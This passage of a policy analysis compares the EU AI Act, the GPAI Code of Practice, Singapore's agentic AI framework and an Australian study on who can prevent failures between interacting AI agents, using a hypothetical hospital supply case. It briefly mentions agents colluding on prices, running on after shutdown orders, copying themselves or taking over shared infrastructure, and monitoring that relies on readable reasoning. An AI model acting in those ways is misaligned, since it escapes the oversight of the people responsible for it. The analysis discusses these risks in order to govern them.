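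Several of these proposals could work together. X and Y could be jointly liable to the patient and then use their logs to divide the damages between them, with any missing record counting against the company that should have kept it. Compulsory insurance would cover a developer that could not pay. X would then have good reason to reject partners without insurance or proper records. That would make public directories less open, but a hospital should not want to depend for its medicine on a company that can't explain a failure or pay for it.

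## AI statutes and government guidance

AI statutes set duties in advance, which a regulator can enforce even if nobody is harmed, whereas liability law helps people only after they have been harmed. The most detailed of these statutes is the European Union's AI Act. It mostly regulates systems individually, but a few of its provisions concern how systems interact.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

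Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. X, Y and Z would be providers, and the hospital would be a deployer. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if the output of their systems is used there, so Z could be covered without knowing it.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them, but it calls its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary".

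The Act's strictest duties for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, or is itself such a product. It is also generally high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, document and test it, and build in human oversight and automatic logging. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

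These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

The hospital's purchasing agent probably won't be high-risk even then. The list mostly covers decisions that directly affect a person's rights or safety. It doesn't include ordering stock, although a late order can injure someone just as badly. X could still accidentally bring a general-purpose agent under the strict rules. According to the draft guidelines, an agent advertised as suitable for almost anything can count as high-risk, and excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes them.

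Since August 2026, a lighter duty has required providers to design agents that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. This protects a human supplier who negotiates with X's agent, but it does not require Y's agent to identify itself to X's agent.

### What the Act requires about interactions

Suppose X also sells a triage agent, which ranks emergency patients by urgency and is therefore high-risk. Several provisions would require X to consider other companies' systems:

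- X's technical documentation must describe how the agent can interact with other AI systems, where applicable.
- The agent must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems.
- X's risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems.
- Once the agent is on the market, X's monitoring must, where relevant, include an analysis of how it interacts with other AI systems.

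Together these come close to a legal duty to inquire. Srinivasan argues that the Act's division into providers and deployers leaves gaps when an agent does something at run time that its designers did not anticipate. The criticism is fair, but X still could not ignore its agent's partners altogether. The larger gap is that nobody has to examine how the two agents behave in combination, since X examines the interaction only from its own side and Y does so only if its own agent is high-risk.

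According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose as a single system when deciding whether the strict rules apply. A company therefore can't escape the rules by splitting a triage system into parts that each look harmless. But another summary, *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026), notes that companies may still be able to treat genuinely separable components as separate systems. And if agents from two unrelated parties form one system, it is unclear who its provider is, because no company put the combination on the market.

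The guidelines are not binding and cover only classification. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which divides duties along the supply chain.

### Where Article 25 fits badly

Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system in a way that makes that system high-risk. The original provider must then help the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

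Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a system, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply. (Free and open-source suppliers are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.)

This works when people choose the supplier. If X wants its triage agent to use Y's agent for summarising medical records, the two companies can sign an agreement, and X can test the agents together before it sells anything.

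Suppose the triage agent finds Y's summarising agent in a public directory while a patient is waiting. X and Y have no written agreement. Their agents could accept standard terms when they connect, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy Article 25. Y sells its agent for summarising documents of any kind, so using it for triage arguably gives it a new, high-risk purpose. X and the hospital are the most likely to count as having made that change, although nobody at either decided to make it.

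The system also needs a new assessment if a change affects whether it complies and was not foreseen in X's original assessment, because such a change counts as a substantial modification. X cannot carry out a new assessment between a patient's arrival and the ranking.

X's safest course would be to let the triage agent use only partners that X has tested and has agreements with. That is a good result for triage, because a hospital should not use software from an unknown provider to help rank emergency patients. But the Act produces this result only indirectly, and only for high-risk systems, so the purchasing agent could still choose partners from a directory. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, makes the more general point that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles.

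### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Under separate rules in the Act, companies that train general-purpose models must document each model and tell the companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. That could include how the model tends to handle uncertain figures, which X, Y and Z would have found useful.

The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models with systemic risk. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, and may consider its autonomy and use of tools. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines since August 2, 2026, according to its *Guidelines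 for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security mentions interactions between AI systems in three places. Under the chapter, developers looking for systemic risks should consider whether a model tends to collude, miscoordinate or conflict with other AI systems. The chapter also lists interactions with other AI systems as a separate source of risk. Its examples of safety measures include techniques for making "ecosystems" of agents safe, such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

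A developer could satisfy all three without ever testing a group of agents. The safety measures are only examples, and signatories have to consider collusion but not necessarily assess it in full. Every signatory must fully assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The attack on Hugging Face would plainly count as a cyberattack, but a cartel of agents running vending machines would need a full assessment only if the developer decided that it posed a systemic risk.

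The Code also requires each developer to decide who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must have adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information. This requirement could have helped at OpenAI, where the people who handled the July outage did not know what their colleagues had seen. These rules do not divide responsibility between companies.

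The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, so it is arguable whether the duties applied to them.

### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, deals with groups of agents more directly. IMDA launched it in January, and Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. Version 1.5, published in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, added a section on risks from several agents.

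That section covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In its example of conflict, a customer-service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent in the same company blocks them to protect revenue. Its example of collusion is competitors' pricing agents settling on high prices by watching each other. IMDA writes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create different kinds of risk.

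Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform providers, tool providers and the companies that build the finished system, but leaves the division of duties among them mostly to contracts. If a contract leaves a gap, the deployer should reconsider whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the late-medicine case, that burden falls on the hospital, which had a contract with X but had never heard of Z.

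Several of IMDA's technical recommendations would have helped the hospital more:

- Agents should exchange information in structured formats instead of free text.
- Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent.
- Permissions should generally not be transferable, so Y's agent could not simply pass on to Z's whatever the hospital had authorised.
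- Developers and deployers should test agents together as well as one by one, and log what passes between them.

IMDA admits that current identity systems work poorly when agents create or instruct other agents. It also notes that testing is harder when agents work across companies, because one company may be unable to inspect another's system.

Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. If a company ignored its guidance, a court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

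### Who can act at each tier

The Gradient Institute's study examines the same problem in terms of who could prevent each kind of failure. Australia's industry department funded the study, but it is analysis, not government policy. It makes no policy recommendations, and under the department's disclaimer, its publication does not commit the government to any course of action.

Reid and colleagues find that an organisation that governs every agent can apply nearly all the controls itself. For example, to prevent agents from running on after the orchestrator that created them shuts down, it can make shutdown orders pass down the chain and give every agent a time limit. It can also require structured handoffs. In one of the study's examples, an employee's assistant sends a booking agent a plain-text request for a flight. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from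 head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request had come on a form, the agent would have found the airport and class fields empty and asked. A form with a required field for the margin of error might also have saved the patient in the late-medicine case.

When several organisations share rules, many controls depend on the members acting together or on whoever runs the platform. The members need an agreement on obligations, disputes and liability, and shared technology for identifying agents, checking messages and monitoring all the agents at once.

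In open environments, an organisation can contain its own agent and verify information from outsiders, but it cannot control what they do. Other controls depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure, some of which does not exist yet. Organisations have the least control over failures involving whole populations of agents, which might copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure or together develop abilities that no single agent has. Reid and colleagues conclude that some coordination gaps are beyond both individual organisations and voluntary coalitions.

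Some problems remain even when one organisation controls the whole system. There are no established methods for evaluating a multi-agent system as a whole. Companies rarely publish the failures they catch internally, so others learn mainly from dramatic public ones. People can currently monitor agents partly because models reason in ordinary language. No single developer can preserve this across the industry if competition pushes the others towards a more efficient form of reasoning.

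Other parties can prevent some of the failures that developers and deployers cannot. In the medicine shortage, for example, a health ministry could have required the wholesaler to limit purchases. Some of the gaps may be easier to close with rules about medicines or prices than with rules about AI.

### Comparing the instruments

The table shows who has duties under each instrument, whether those duties cover one system or the interaction, what records the instrument calls for, and whether it is binding.

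| Instrument | Who has duties | One system or the interaction? | Records | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | One system, including its dealings with others | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act: models with systemic risk | Model developers | One model | Model documentation, evaluations and serious incidents | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
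| Code of Practice | Model developers that sign it | One model, with collusion and conflict to be considered | A safety framework and a report on each model | No, but it is a way to show compliance with the Act |
| IMDA's framework | Mainly deployers | Both | Agents' actions, messages and delegated permissions | No |
| Reid and colleagues' study | Nobody | The interaction | Suggests logging handoffs and how agents interpreted them | No |

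The binding rules each apply to a single system or model, and the documents that deal fully with interactions are voluntary. Nothing in the table would clearly have required Y to keep Z's forecast or show it to the hospital. California's AB 316 and AB 325 do not fill this gap, because AB 316 only removes a defence after harm has occurred and AB 325 covers only pricing.

### Whether interactions need rules of their own

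Srinivasan would require handoff records and verifiable identities for agents. The late-medicine case supports this, because the AI Act does not require Y to keep handoff records if its agent is not high-risk.

Many people would reply that such rules are premature. Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect agents on purpose, and both IMDA and the Commission describe their understanding as unfinished. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries advise companies to manage the risks within existing security frameworks instead of inventing new ones, ASIS International reports. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their advice to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.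 If a law had prescribed a format for handoffs in 2025, it would have come before the first stable version of A2A.

Another objection is that rules for interactions would favour large companies. If required tests with common partners cost $200,000 a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company that earns $2 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion. Contracts have a similar effect. If twenty companies all need written agreements with one another, they have to negotiate 190, and a newcomer needs twenty more before its agent can work with all of theirs.

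One of IMDA's case studies suggests that buyers' caution may already put small companies at a disadvantage, even without a law. By default, the drug company MSD keeps the agents in its suppliers' software from acting outside that software. This is sensible because nobody has thoroughly tested what those agents do across different platforms. But a supplier with a complete set of products can still offer agents that work together, while a small company whose agent depends on connecting to others' systems may be excluded.

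Both objections are convincing against a law requiring every developer to run a fixed set of multi-agent tests, because nobody knows yet which tests predict failures in real use, and the cost would fall hardest on small companies. They are much weaker against a duty to keep records. Y can save the forecast it received and the promise it sent without knowing how multi-agent systems fail, and the cost of storing messages grows with the number of deliveries, so a small company would pay less. Regulators lack evidence about failures between companies largely because nobody has to record or report them, so waiting for better evidence is also partly self-defeating.

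A first rule could apply only when one company's agent hands work to another's and a mistake could injure someone. It could let companies use any format that preserves what each agent sent and received. Standard terms would similarly address the problem of contracts, since twenty companies would need only twenty acceptances instead of 190 negotiations, one for each pair.

Agent identity is harder to legislate for, because NIST and others are still working out how agents from unconnected companies should recognise one another. But a directory can already ask for the legal name and address of the company behind each agent it lists. An investigator would then know which company to contact, though the listing would not prove that a particular message came from that company's agent.
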